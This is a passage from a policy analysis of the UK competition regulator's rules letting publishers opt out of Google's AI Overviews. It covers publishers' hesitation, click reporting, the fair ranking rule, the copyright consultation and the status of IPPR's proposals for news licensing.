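Google's opt-out is a switch in Search Console, its service for website owners. Google said it would act on publishers' choices from 17 June, Search Engine Journal reported, and the switch appeared on some American accounts in July. The rule covers only answers shown to users in Britain, so wider availability is useful to British publishers that also earn money overseas, such as the Guardian, which gets 38% of its revenue there.

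Many publishers have held off using Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, reported on 10 November that some, including the Daily Mail, wanted to see Google's click figures first. A week earlier, Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, had reported that Google had nothing to announce about click reporting. Google's duty to supply the figures took effect on 3 December. Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, told German website owners with British readers about this date.

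The new figures will show how many visits a site gets from AI features, which it would lose by leaving, but not how many readers would come back through ordinary links. That depends on what people do when the site is missing from the overview. A publisher could find out by withholding a random half of its new articles from AI features and comparing their search visits with those of the other half, which will be practical once page-level controls arrive in March. The result would apply only to a publisher leaving by itself. If many left together, AI Overviews might get worse or appear less often, and each publisher could gain more than it would by leaving alone.

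Opting out may also hurt publishers more than it appears to. Search Engine Journal reported that John Shehata, the founder of NewzDash, which sells search tracking to publishers, thinks a site that opts out would probably disappear from the Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews. Google has not confirmed this. The ban on penalties covers results outside AI features, so it may not protect a site's place in a news box inside an AI Overview. This could determine whether a news site that depends on Top Stories opts out.

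Spencer Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, and Todd Davies, a doctoral student at University College London who used to work at Google, argued before the decision that an opt-out would be ineffective. They told the CMA that European Union law already gives press publishers a right to refuse or demand a fee, and that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right. They favoured mandatory licensing. The prisoner's dilemma above uses invented numbers but illustrates the same problem, that a right each publisher uses separately does little if each one loses by using it. Rahul Jain, the head of Noble, also expects opting out to hurt most publishers, but his company sells services that help brands appear in AI answers.

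Others were more positive. According to Steptoe, the News Media Association called the requirements a significant step towards a fairer digital economy. The PPA, which represents magazine and specialist publishers, welcomed the rule but objected that publishers cannot leave AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work but thought they were unnecessary and would add complexity.

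The BBC, the Guardian's owner and the Daily Mail's owner had asked for a stronger measure that would make Google use separate crawlers for Search and AI, so that a site could block the AI crawler. The CMA judged separate crawlers and controls about equally effective, since someone would have to check how Google used the pages in either case. It chose controls because a second crawler covering the whole web would cost both Google and website owners more.

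### Google alone, and no price

The requirement does not apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity, two of the four tools IPPR tested. The CMA can impose conduct requirements only on firms it has designated as having strategic market status, and by June 2026 it had opened investigations for that status only into Google, Apple and Microsoft. During the consultation, the International Center for Law and Economics warned that Google would need publishers' consent while its AI rivals faced only ordinary copyright law, and Google made a similar complaint. The difference is defensible, because only Google could use its control of search to make publishers accept its AI features. But it leaves a gap for readers, because Google must attribute its sources clearly and no similar British rule applies to the most popular AI tool for news.

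The order also leaves payment to negotiation. CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell said publishers need "appropriate bargaining power" over the use of their content, and the regulator expects the opt-out to provide it. Steptoe believes the lack of a payment mechanism critically limits the rule's practical effect.

The CMA has considered going further since at least June 2025, when its plan for regulating Google listed fair and reasonable terms, including payment, among the issues that needed more evidence. In January 2026, when it published the draft rule, it said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on terms. In *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, another law firm, Macfarlanes, saw this as part of an apparent reduction in the CMA's ambition.

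Some respondents, including the Daily Mail's owner, urged the CMA to move faster, arguing that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave. In June the CMA answered that it would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed, particularly because Google had just announced that it would build more AI into Search. This is more encouraging for publishers than the January statement, but it does not commit the CMA to acting. It is also unclear when the 12 months began. They end in June 2027 if counted from the decision, or in December 2027 if counted from when most of the controls became compulsory.

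Since then the CMA has worked on other parts of Google's business, without setting terms for news. On 17 June it imposed requirements on fair ranking and on letting users transfer their search data. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) records that in September it consulted on making it easier for people to choose a different search service.

The fair ranking rule does address one of IPPR's worries, that AI companies give prominence to the outlets they pay. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank ordinary results, including those in its AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. When the CMA proposed the rule in January, it gave favouring websites that have commercial arrangements with Google as an example of unfair ranking. If Google pays the Guardian, it should not rank the Guardian higher in return. OpenAI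 faces no such rule for ChatGPT.

Google's offers to major British publishers, which Ponsford reported in August, will be an early test of the CMA's approach. The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as a sign of whether bargaining has improved. The number of deals would be a poor measure, because Google could sign the largest groups and leave hundreds of local papers with nothing. Confidential terms also keep small publishers from learning what their work might be worth. The CMA can use its legal powers to obtain the contracts, so it could compare what different publishers receive.

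### Copyright and the government's response

In December 2024 the government began consulting on what was then its preferred option, a copyright exception that would let AI developers train on published works unless the owner objected. Publishers campaigned against it, and the News Media Association's *AI & Copyright* cites a review by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum that found no evidence that a broad exception would bring a net benefit to the economy. The review also found that a market in training licences already existed and could grow. The association's members would earn money from that market, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

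The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. In the report, the government dropped its preference for the exception but did not choose a replacement. This fell short of ruling out any new exception, which Owen Meredith, who leads the News Media Association, had asked ministers to do in IPPR's press release. In June the CMA still described the government's work in this area as "separate and ongoing".

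Copyright law has therefore stayed as IPPR wanted, but mainly because the government has not decided what to do. That uncertainty affects prices. If they expect Parliament to allow free training, AI companies have a reason to delay signing licences and publishers have a reason to accept low offers. The exception was also about training, whereas IPPR tested retrieval, so a decision on it would not necessarily determine what publishers can charge when an AI tool fetches a new article to answer a question.

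Neither the government nor the CMA appears to have responded publicly to IPPR's proposals for labels, a licensing taskforce or a BBC-led AI service. An industry-run coalition that the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times helped to found is working on shared licensing standards, but it has no independent chair appointed by government and no guaranteed place for small local publishers.

| IPPR's proposal | Status in December 2026 |
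|---|---|
| Fair payment through collective licences | No legal requirement; publishers are developing shared standards, while Google negotiates separate deals |
| Independent licensing taskforce | No public sign of one |
| CMA rules to bring Google to the table | Partly adopted: most duties took effect on 3 December 2026, with page-level controls due by 3 March 2027; no rule on payment |
| No weakening of copyright law | Law unchanged, but the government has not settled its policy |
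| Standard "nutrition labels" | No requirement; Google alone must attribute sources clearly in its AI search features |
| Public money for local and investigative news | No public response to IPPR's proposal |
| BBC-led AI news service | No public commitment from the government or the BBC |
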